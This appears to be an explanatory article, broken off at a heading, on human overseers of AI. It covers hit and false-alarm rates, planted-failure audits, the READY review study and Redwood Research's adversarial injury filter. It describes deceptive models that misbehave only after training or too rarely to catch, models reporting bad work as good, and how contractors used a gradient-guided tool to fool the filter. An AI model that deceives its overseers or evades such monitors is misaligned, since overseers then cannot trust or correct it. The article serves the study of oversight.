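# Human overseers with AI tools: the skill, reliability and working conditions that scalable oversight requires

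## What human overseers do and what tools they are given

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on these two activities, monitoring and intervening, and adds that an organisation has to appoint overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer is a person whose verdict on a model's behaviour helps to train the model, clears it for release or stops it.

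Scalable oversight uses AI help so that people can supervise systems they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces the phrase to Amodei and colleagues, who used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" because, as *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) explains, "scalable" can also suggest spreading oversight across a large number of inputs. The ambiguity matters because overseers can face outputs that are too hard to judge or easy outputs that are too numerous to review.

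### Why people judge, and why they need help

Human overseers judge AI behaviour that a program can't check, such as whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is sound. Where a program can check the answer, as it can with a sum or a finished game of chess, developers can train on the program's result instead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set aside the cases a program can check before they turn to human judgement.

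Developers use many of these judgments to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the main model to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. A rater's consistent mistakes therefore affect far more outputs than the rater saw. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of such errors in the training signal.

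Overseers' verdicts also inform decisions about whether to approve a model for release. In 2025, Anthropic assessed models from its competitor OpenAI with an auditing agent built on its own Claude model. The agent produced thousands of simulated interactions in unusual settings, and staff then worked from Claude's summaries and their own manual review. In one of its 2026 assessments, Anthropic also used several other kinds of evidence, including reports from pilot use and a review of the training data.

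Once a model is in use, people check it again, usually after an automated filter has flagged something. IT Brief UK reported in 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI passed to human reviewers. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. AISI expects it to be common for automated filters to screen first and for a person to confirm the result before anyone takes a costly step.

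People cannot keep up with this work unaided. Some outputs are hard to check because of their length. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages, each of which would take expert lawyers a very long time to verify. Other outputs require specialised skill to judge, and their example is a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AISI gives a more ordinary example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. This difficulty is usually called the capability gap, meaning how much more able the overseen system is than its overseer at the task. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on extending human feedback to harder problems, Leike describes the gap as two lines on a graph. The difficulty of the tasks that AI can attempt rises with progress, while the difficulty of the tasks that people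 can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expects ordinary human feedback to start failing around where the lines cross.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. They cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI already writes 75% or more of their new code. Speed makes this worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can act faster than anyone can review what it did.

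*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that efforts to improve people's judgement through careful selection, training, or interfaces that point to the decisions that matter will fall short, because human judgement has limits that no interface removes. It turns instead to methods that split a hard task into subtasks a person can check, then use those judgements to assess the whole task.

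### One decision from start to finish

In the contract example, someone first chooses an input, which is a client's instructions. It may come from ordinary traffic, or a tester may have written it to provoke a mistake. This choice limits the oversight that follows, because people can judge only the behaviour that an input has brought out. The model then returns its several thousand pages.

Next, tools produce evidence. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, a second AI trained to find flaws in contracts picks out a few lines. This is a black-box tool, which has access only to a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box tool also has access to the model's internals, and might report what was happening inside the model as it wrote those lines. The overseer compares the lines with what the client wanted and decides whether the flaw is real. The overseer can err by passing a bad clause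 or by condemning a good one.

The last step is to act on the verdict. In training, a negative verdict lowers the output's score, which makes similar outputs less likely. Before release, it may hold a model back. For systems already in use, Gaube and colleagues list the possible interventions as correcting an output, halting a process, flagging or escalating a case, and retraining or redesigning the system. They insist that the overseer needs enough understanding to see that action is called for and enough control to carry it out. An overseer who has the responsibility but lacks that control provides only the appearance of oversight.

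The saving in this story comes from the overseer not reading the contract, which is also the weak point. The verdict covers only a few lines, so any confidence in the other pages depends on the second AI having checked them properly.

### Three jobs

The work divides into three jobs, though one person may hold more than one of them.

One job is searching for failures. An airline employee might try twenty wordings of the same refund request before the company's chatbot promises money the airline does not owe. The wording that worked is an adversarial example, an input that someone finds or builds on purpose to make a model fail. In adversarial training, the developers label such inputs, train the model on them and send the employee back to look for more. Tools for this job speed up the search, for example by proposing new wordings.

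Overseers also read evidence about the model's internals. For example, a mail filter might throw away a genuine invoice, and a tool might highlight the words that most influenced the decision. If the highlighted word is the sender's surname, the overseer has evidence that the name affected the decision, which the filter's verdict alone would not show. The highlighted word is an interpretability output, a term that covers anything a tool reports about a model's internal workings, including synthesised images and named features. Because the overseer sees only the tool's report of those workings, they have to judge the tool as well as the model.

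Overseers' most familiar job is judging AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Tools for this job criticise the output, check its facts or do part of the rating. Google DeepMind's researchers call such help rater assistance.

### Where the jobs appear in the early proposals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) already included all three jobs. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the leading plans of the time on four criteria. Two concerned cost and usefulness. The third, outer alignment, was whether the objective that developers train for is a good one. The fourth, inner alignment, was whether the trained model really pursues that objective or merely behaves as if it did, which is what the overseer helps to check. All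 eleven plans include some inspection of the model, but they differ considerably in who does it and how much help they get.

| Proposals in Hubinger's survey | Who inspects the model | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | People, after training | Developers discard the model and start again |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A person helped by an earlier version of the model | Developers fix the problem or change approach |
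| Five plans with relaxed adversarial training | A person helped by a model | Training pushes the model away from the behaviour |
| Microscope AI and STEM AI, which restrict what the model does or thinks about | People with transparency tools | In microscope AI, developers halt |
| Narrow reward modelling with transparency tools | A person without the model's help | The finding goes into training as feedback |
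| Debate with transparency tools | Two models inspect each other before a human judge | The model caught out loses the debate |

In the simplest plan, people train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation. They then use transparency tools and adversarial training to look for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour in the agent. "Transparency tools" was Hubinger's name for what most researchers now call interpretability tools.

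The amplification plans give the overseer more help. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers questions with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), so that the model learns to do alone what the person and the model could do together. The person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Each time the target of imitation changes, Amp(M) also inspects the model, using transparency tools and adversarial attacks. Relaxed adversarial training goes further and trains the model directly to lower the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. These plans are attractive because the overseer becomes more capable as the model does. Hubinger notes that the overseer is always at least as strong as whatever the model was learning to imitate.

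He did not think this settled the matter, because a model might overtake its own target by finding a more compact way of doing what the target does. Even a weaker model could escape detection if hiding deception is easier than finding it. Under the simplest plan, he thought inspection could plausibly catch a non-deceptive model that had learned the wrong goal, but was unlikely to catch one actively trying to fool the tools. One way round this is to verify some simpler property that rules out deception. His candidate was myopia, meaning that a model picks its outputs by a fixed standard and not by their consequences. This would be easier for the overseer to recognise, provided that the tools could show it.

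Five years later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted feedback on a single output to be as good as a person could give who understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. No such person exists, so the AI has to supply the reasons. In debate, their leading example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's output, and the human judge only has to weigh those flaws. Their plan also involves searching for failures, both by looking for inputs on which the model goes wrong and by having red teams try to break the developer's safeguards. Interpretability was meant to inform the overseer about the model's reasoning, but in April 2025 Shah and colleagues considered the field too young for that use. By June 2026 Anthropic was citing interpretability analyses in its assessment of the Claude model Mythos 5, as evidence on whether the model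 registered that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Anthropic and OpenAI have described AI-written summaries and automated alerts that help human reviewers, but these tools lack the protocols' structure, which is meant to keep the assisting AI honest.

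### The assumption that the proposals share

These plans all assume that someone can recognise bad behaviour when they see it. Leike states the general principle behind this assumption, that evaluating something is easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people choose between smartphones they could not build. A reviewer who would never have found a bug in a large code base can often confirm it when an assistant names the line and an input that triggers the fault. Leike grants that there are exceptions, with cryptography the obvious place to look for them, and says the important question is whether the principle holds for the tasks that matter. He believes it does for academic research, including AI safety research, which is a much bolder claim than the one about smartphones.

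The bug example assumes less than the general principle does, because the reviewer only has to be able to evaluate the one fault that the assistant points out, not the whole code base. This makes the idea attractive for very capable systems, but it relies heavily on the assistant, which may miss faults or not report those it finds. Leike proposes that people first train assistants on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use those assistants to evaluate harder tasks, and so on. He concedes that the scheme soon reaches assistants whose own work nobody can check directly, and that knowing when to trust them is an open problem.

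Some model behaviour may also be impossible to explain to an overseer. Shah and colleagues accept that a model may act on statistical patterns that have no short description in words, in which case an honest assistant would have nothing to point to. Their method reduces questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that they "hypothesize can be supervised", but they warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions.

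## How reliable a verdict must be and how to measure it

Overseers who sometimes make mistakes can still be useful if developers know how often they err and in which direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that designers of AI agents have paid little attention to what would. Measuring reliability starts with counting two kinds of mistake separately.

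### Hits, false alarms and prevalence

The hit rate is the share of bad items that an overseer flags, and unflagged bad items are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that the overseer flags. The practical meaning of these rates depends on prevalence, the share of bad items among the items reviewed.

Suppose an overseer reads 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work, and 10 of them contain something bad. With a hit rate of 80%, the overseer flags 8 of the 10. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the overseer also flags about 500 of the 9,990 good transcripts. Only 8 of the roughly 508 flagged transcripts, or about 1.6%, contain a real problem.

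The same overseer's flags would be right much more often if failures were common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were bad, the overseer would correctly flag 800 of them and wrongly flag 450 good ones, so 64% of the flags would be right. Researchers who test overseers on a set where half the items are bad therefore learn little about how often a flag will be right in ordinary traffic.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. In the first example, the overseer gives the right verdict on about 95% of the transcripts, but someone who passed every transcript unread would be right on 99.9% of them.

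### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer can always catch more bad items by becoming more suspicious, but will also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, separates this change from a real improvement in the ability to tell good items from bad. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

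The theory assumes that each transcript arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Bad transcripts arouse more on average than good ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer flags every transcript that arouses more suspicion than a threshold (or criterion). Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in units of the ranges' spread.

Researchers can work out both quantities from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which assume that both ranges follow bell curves of equal width:

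d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the threshold, and z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. An H of 80% has a z of 0.84 and an F of 5% has a z of −1.64, so the overseer in the example has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4. A positive c means that the overseer leans towards passing items. If d′ stays the same and only the threshold moves, the 10,000 transcripts come out like this:

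| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Bad transcripts caught, of 10 | Good transcripts flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (quick to flag) | 95% | 20% | 9.5 | about 2,000 |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 |
| High (slow to flag) | 46% | 0.5% | 4.6 | about 50 |

Raising the hit rate from 80% to 95% catches 1.5 more bad transcripts on average but causes about 1,500 more false alarms, or 1,000 for each extra catch. A thousand unnecessary checks may be worthwhile if a miss could let an attacker into a company's network, but they are a waste of time if a miss means that a customer gets a rude reply, so no single hit rate is good enough for every purpose. A hit rate is also of little use without a false alarm rate because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, an overseer who faced no limit on false alarms could catch every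 error by rejecting everything.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a nearly identical calculation for a hypothetical 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. Its committee assumed a more accurate lie detector than the research supported. At one threshold, the test caught 8 of the spies but also failed 1,598 loyal employees. At another, it failed only 39 loyal employees, but 8 of the 10 spies passed. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.8 in both cases. Human auditors with AI help face the same trade-off on a harder task. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 51% hit rate with 31% false alarms at one threshold, and an 82% hit rate with 73% false alarms at a lower one.

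The committee advised agencies to treat a failed lie detector test only as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors can often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that lie detection has no such follow-up. Overseers of AI often do have one, because someone can reread a flagged transcript more slowly. The 508 flagged transcripts are about a twentieth of the original set, and bad ones are 16 times as common among them as in that set.

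To reduce both kinds of error together, overseers need better evidence or more skill in reading it. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction between a cue reaching the overseer in time and the overseer being able to notice it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models the total evidence as the sum of a baseline, the contribution of human skill over a number of inspection steps, and the contribution of an automated checker. The miss rate falls as the total grows. In the running example, doubling the evidence would cut the miss rate from 20% to about 3% with no more false alarms. But if the automated checker had been supplying half of the original evidence and then broke down, the miss rate would rise from 20% to about 45%.

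Some changes that look like improvements only move the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines what happens when an overseer also sees a long record of the steps behind an AI's recommendation. The overseers were language models, and the researchers planted errors for them to find. They argue that more detail gives an overseer more to verify, which pushes the threshold towards rejection, so the overseer rejects more correct work. A developer who counted only the errors caught might mistake this for better oversight.

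### What a clean record proves

Overseers often review a large batch and find nothing wrong. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent items contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 3,000 clean reviews, an overseer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 0.1% of the time.

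*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. This happens because 3/n is an upper limit. Ten clean reviews would be consistent with a failure rate as high as roughly a quarter, but they would not be evidence that the system fails that often.

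The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial with no recorded harms to ask how thorough the methods for detecting them were. If an overseer's hit rate is known, the limit becomes 3/(n × hit rate), because a failure is counted only if it occurs and the overseer notices it. The 3,000 clean reviews support a limit of 0.125% at a hit rate of 80%, but only 0.5% at a hit rate of 20%.

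One confirmed failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit for a perfect overseer from 0.1% to about 0.16%, which is still informative. Rare failures are a more serious difficulty because they require so many reviews. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million times would take 3 million clean reviews from perfect overseers or 3.75 million from overseers with an 80% hit rate, and no team of people reads that much carefully.

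All of these figures hold only if the items are independent and typical of what the system will handle. Three thousand transcripts from one customer making similar requests may amount to only a few dozen independent tests. Finding no failures in a sample of ordinary traffic also does not rule out failures on the unusual inputs an attacker would choose.

### What a second overseer adds

If two overseers each miss 20% of bad items and their misses are independent, only 4% of bad items get past both. In the running example, that would leave less than one bad transcript undetected on average.

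The effect on false alarms depends on how the team combines the verdicts. If the team acts on a single flag, the false alarm rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. If it acts only when both overseers flag a transcript, the hit rate drops to 64%, but the false alarm rate drops to 0.25%, or about 25 good transcripts wrongly flagged. A single overseer who raised the threshold to get the same false alarm rate would catch only about 37% of bad transcripts. The team does better because the second overseer adds new evidence, which a single overseer cannot get by changing the threshold.

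Adding a second overseer cuts missed bad items from 20% to 4% only if the two overseers make mistakes independently. Suppose that 10% of bad items are invisible to everyone, perhaps because the transcript leaves out the step where the harm happened. If each overseer still misses 20% overall, each misses one in nine of the visible items. Together they miss the invisible 10% plus about 1% more, or 11% in total. A third overseer would bring this down to 10.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 10%.

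Overseers with the same training and tools are likely to share blind spots. If two overseers read the same AI summary and it omits a fault, both will probably miss it. AISI suggests testing whether raters judge better after discussing their preferences. Discussion might help them notice more, but it also makes their mistakes less independent. A second overseer who works from different evidence may therefore help more than a more skilled one who works from the same evidence.

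### Random and systematic errors in training

The effect of errors in training data depends on whether they are random. Random errors largely cancel out, so a reward model fitted to thousands of ratings can be much more accurate than any one rater. For example, if an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and raters' independent scores scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 100 scores will typically be off by about 0.2.

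Now suppose that every rater also gives an extra point for a confident tone. The average settles at 7, and collecting more ratings only brings it closer to 7. The reward model learns that a confident tone is worth a point, and the main model learns to sound confident. An overseer's error rate alone is therefore not enough to predict the damage to expect in training. A rater who makes random errors on 10% of code samples mostly slows learning down. A rater who approves every sample with a particular security hole may have the same error rate, but teaches the model that the hole is acceptable.

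AISI also proposes pooling several raters' responses and giving more weight to the more confident responses. This should reduce the effect of random errors and of biases that differ from person to person, but not of a bias that all the raters share. It could make the pooled verdict less accurate if raters are most confident where they are wrong.

Systematic error can also grow over time. Mitchell and colleagues say that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs, and warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the weakened oversight. For example, if tired users approve an agent's careless steps and the developer trains on those approvals, the next version will be more careless.

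### Measuring hit rates with planted failures

An overseer's hit rate cannot be calculated from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many bad items the overseer missed. One solution is to mix known bad items in with the real ones and count how many the overseer catches. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this as a way for AI companies to show how well they still review their agents' work. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of its agents' activity, and report the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers found. It would also report the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix.

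Using more plants gives a more precise estimate of an overseer's hit rate. An overseer who catches 40 of 50 has a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. With 400 caught out of 500, the interval narrows to about 76% to 83%. These intervals come from the Wilson formula, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also uses for the rates at which people identify AI conversation partners. Uncertainty about the hit rate also affects calculations that depend on it. The 3,000 clean reviews support a limit of 0.125% on the failure rate if the true hit rate is 80%, but 0.15% if it is 67%.

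In that conversation study, people could also answer "not sure", and the researchers left those answers out of the hit rate. Measuring overseers' hit rates also requires a rule for unsure verdicts, and the right rule depends on what happens to an item after the overseer says "not sure". Suppose an overseer flags 30 of 50 plants, passes 10 and is unsure about 10. The hit rate is 75% if the unsure verdicts are left out, 60% if they count as misses, and 80% if they count as hits because each one leads to a further check.

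Overseers' hit rate on planted faults applies to real failures only if the planted faults resemble them. Testers tend to plant faults they know how to make, and these may be cruder than the faults a capable model produces. Planted faults may also be easier to spot because they look out of place. Overseers may be more alert than usual if they see planted faults far more often than they would see real failures. AISI points out that nearly all the items auditors see in real use would be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

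Lie detector research had a similar problem. The National Research Council judged that laboratory studies overestimated accuracy, because mock crimes varied less than real ones and a person who failed the test faced no serious consequences. Field studies used real cases, but the researchers often could not establish who had been lying, and some examiners already knew the evidence. The committee thought that these studies probably overestimated accuracy too. AI oversight can likewise be tested with planted failures, which are known to be failures but may be unrealistic, or with real incidents, which usually come to light only because someone caught them. A sensible compromise is to model the planted failures on past incidents and treat the resulting detection rate as a likely overestimate.

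The committee also worried about people who deliberately try to beat the test. Testing overseers on planted failures that are not concealed gives little indication of how they would do against a model that hides what it is doing.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When bad items are rare, two overseers can agree on nearly every item without ever flagging the same one. Agreement between overseers is therefore a poor substitute for planted failures, though it takes less work to measure. If two overseers review the same 1,000 items, each flags 10, and 5 of the flags fall on the same items, they agree on 990 items, or 99%. If they had no flags in common, they would still agree on 98%.

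Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flag 1% of items at random will agree 98.02% of the time, so kappa in the example is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement and slightly below 0 if the overseers shared no flags. A value of 0.49 is consistent with the two overseers often flagging different items.

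Kappa measures only consistency. Two overseers who fall for the same trick will agree on the wrong verdict. The National Research Council made this point about lie detectors, noting that consistent results are of little use unless the test measures what it is supposed to measure. When raters' judgments are used to train a reward model, strong agreement could even be a sign of a shared bias that the model learns.

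The overlap between two overseers' flags can be more useful once someone has confirmed that the flags are right. If all 15 flagged items in the example are really bad, each overseer found 5 of the other's 10, which suggests a hit rate of about 50% for each. Ten items would then be about half of all the bad ones, so there should be about 20, of which both overseers missed about 5. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. However, the method requires the overseers' mistakes to be independent, and the estimate leaves out items that neither overseer could detect.

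### How much human review a system needs

Since people cannot check everything, organisations want to send reviewers the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human review 16 AI systems would need to reach a set level of reliability. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

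Each system answered 750 audit questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and it stated its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence reached a threshold, the answer stood. Otherwise the case went to a person. The reliability R of the whole arrangement is

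R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases that the system keeps, a is how often it is right on those, and h is how often human review gets the right answer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above their target of 76%. They then tested that threshold on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that R was at least 76%.

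| System | Right without review | Cases sent to people | Lowest human success rate at which it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Does not qualify |

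Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review because its confidence is a worse guide to its mistakes. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. By the formula, about 84% of the answers that Sonnet 5 kept were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

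GLM-5.2 sent the fewest cases to people and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It failed because the researchers could be confident only that its true reliability was at least 72.5%, which is below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence levels, and none gave a workable threshold, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues warn against comparing systems at a single target for this reason. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a better confidence signal, but it had to send 61.9% of cases to people, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

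The researchers assumed, rather than measured, that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received, and much of the result depends on that number. Under this assumption, no arrangement can be more than 90% reliable, and even at a target of 85% every system sends over 90% of its cases to people. If reviewers succeeded 80% of the time, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax M3 would no longer qualify with their chosen thresholds. Reviewers could plausibly do that badly, because the cases that reach them are those where the system's confidence was lowest, and these may be hard for people as well.

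The method also relies on the system's stated confidence. This is reasonable for unintended mistakes in hospital audits, where the systems were wrong on roughly a quarter to a third of the cases. It would give little protection against a system that confidently reports bad work as good, because no person would see those cases. An organisation could check for both problems by planting cases with known answers, some among the cases sent to reviewers and some among those the system keeps.

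## Searching for failures with adversarial example tools

Reading ordinary outputs is a slow way to find rare failures, so developers also ask people to provoke them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, is the main test of people doing this with a purpose-built tool. It examined whether repeated rounds of attack and retraining could make a system almost never fail in one particular way.

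### Redwood's injury filter

The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. One language model, the generator, proposed continuations. A smaller one, the classifier, estimated how likely each continuation was to contain an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the continuation and tried another. A continuation that contained an injury but passed the classifier stood in for a catastrophe.

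The team chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them but no program can do so reliably. The labellers still needed a definition. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and either new or worse than the first three sentences suggested. Illness and death also counted.

More than 100 people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Most training snippets (89%) had only one labeller. Each test snippet had two, and a third person settled any disagreement. The two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets but only 0.39% of the ordinary ones, partly because injuries are rare in ordinary snippets. Text that the classifier misclassified was often hard for people to judge too.

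Redwood could use a very low rejection threshold, because a false alarm only meant generating another sentence. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet raters liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. Of 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and each classifier missed two or three of those.

### Three rounds of attack

Redwood trained a baseline classifier on ordinary labelled snippets, then attacked it in three rounds, adding the new examples to the training data after each round.

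| Round | Source of the examples | Training examples | Share that labellers called injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote them unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrase | GPT-3, a language model, reworded the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the manual round, contractors typed a story into a web page and checked the classifier's score. They could submit the story if the score was below 5% and they believed the story contained an injury. Labellers agreed that it did less than half the time. Someone who has spent twenty minutes trying to produce a failure may be a poor judge of whether they have succeeded, so someone else needs to check.

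The tool for the last round gave contractors an injurious snippet to start from, so they didn't have to invent a story. It highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. Clicking on a word opened a menu of replacements that would fit the sentence, ranked by how much each would lower the score. The highlighting was white-box because it used the classifier's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes in each word's internal representation. Ranking the replacements required only the classifier's scores.

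Ziegler and colleagues describe one attack in detail. It began with a character who expects to search through a hundred bodies, and the initial score was 67%. Over 23 minutes the attacker brought it down to 0.2%. Most of the reduction came from the suggested words, but they tended to damage the sense of the passage, and repairing it by hand sometimes raised the score again. At one point, a rewritten ending raised the score from 0.6% to 7.2%, and more suggestions then cut it to 0.3%. The tool could identify changes that would lower the score, but the attacker had to make sure that the passage still made sense and still contained an injury.

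### How to read the search times

The team measured how long contractors took to find a failure in the baseline classifier and in the final one, which had been through all three rounds.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Final | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The tool cut the time contractors needed to find a failure by about 35% on the baseline classifier and 41% on the final one. Adversarial training roughly doubled that time, with or without the tool. Contractors with the tool took six minutes longer to break the final classifier than unaided contractors took to break the baseline, so the tool offset most of the gain from training.

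"Time to find a failure" is the total time that people spend attacking divided by the number of failures they find, so it depends on the people and the tool they use. It is useful when random sampling finds too few failures to compare classifiers. Two people labelled each of 100,033 snippets of ordinary text, but the four classifiers had only two or three misses each, too few to rank them. The time to find a failure differed clearly between them.

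The time it takes to find a failure does not measure how many failures remain. A classifier with ten weaknesses and one with ten thousand could both take 26 minutes to break, if the weaknesses were equally hard to find. The time also depends on the attackers' habits. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the podcast host Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies. Their search time may have risen mainly because those strategies had stopped working, and someone with a new idea might still succeed in minutes.

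Search time also does not measure how often a failure would happen in use. The team estimated that about 3 in 100,000 of the continuations that the baseline classifier accepted contained an injury. Finding one at random would mean reading about 33,000 accepted continuations, which would take some 90 hours at ten seconds each. Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes, but they could write passages that the generator would hardly ever produce. The final classifier's estimated failure rate was 2.2 in 100,000, and the margins of error were far wider than the difference between the two rates. Adversarial training had made failures harder for contractors to find, but it had not measurably changed how often they happened by accident.

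Ziegler suggested to Filan that these two measures loosely match two ways a deceptive model might behave. It could misbehave only after a clear sign that training was over, which a deliberate search might reproduce. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably not catch it, but often enough to eventually do harm in use. A long search time offers some reassurance about the first kind of model but very little about the second.

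### Contractors and researchers

Most of the failures contractors found involved indirect injuries. In the worst of ten examples sampled from attacks on the baseline classifier, a character remarks that someone's injured hand is their only one. In the worst of ten from attacks on the final classifier, a woman jumps to her death before the continuation begins, and the continuation only implies that her father, whom she meets in the afterlife, had died too. One researcher rated the samples without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found that the later failures tended to be less severe.

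A member of the team then tried the tool and, after about an hour, produced a continuation in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, before the sentence rambles on about disguised ships and espionage. The classifier accepted it. This hour can't be fairly compared with the contractors' average of 26 minutes, because the researcher was looking for a much more serious failure. One success by one person is also little evidence about researchers in general. But it did show that the final classifier could still miss an explicit death and that the contractors' results had made it look better than it was.

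Ziegler and colleagues attribute the difference partly to researchers using different rules of thumb from contractors. Incentives probably mattered too, because the team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which rewarded the mildest injury that still counted. In hindsight, the team thought it should have rewarded severity. The results are also harder to interpret because the test labels mistakenly had no "unsure" option, so some borderline snippets were labelled as injuries.

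This contrast is a reason for caution about treating people's failure to find something as evidence of safety. If Redwood had employed only the contractors, it might have concluded that the remaining failures were mild. A single researcher's find is not enough to establish which personal qualities predict success at this work.

### How the team and its critics judged the result

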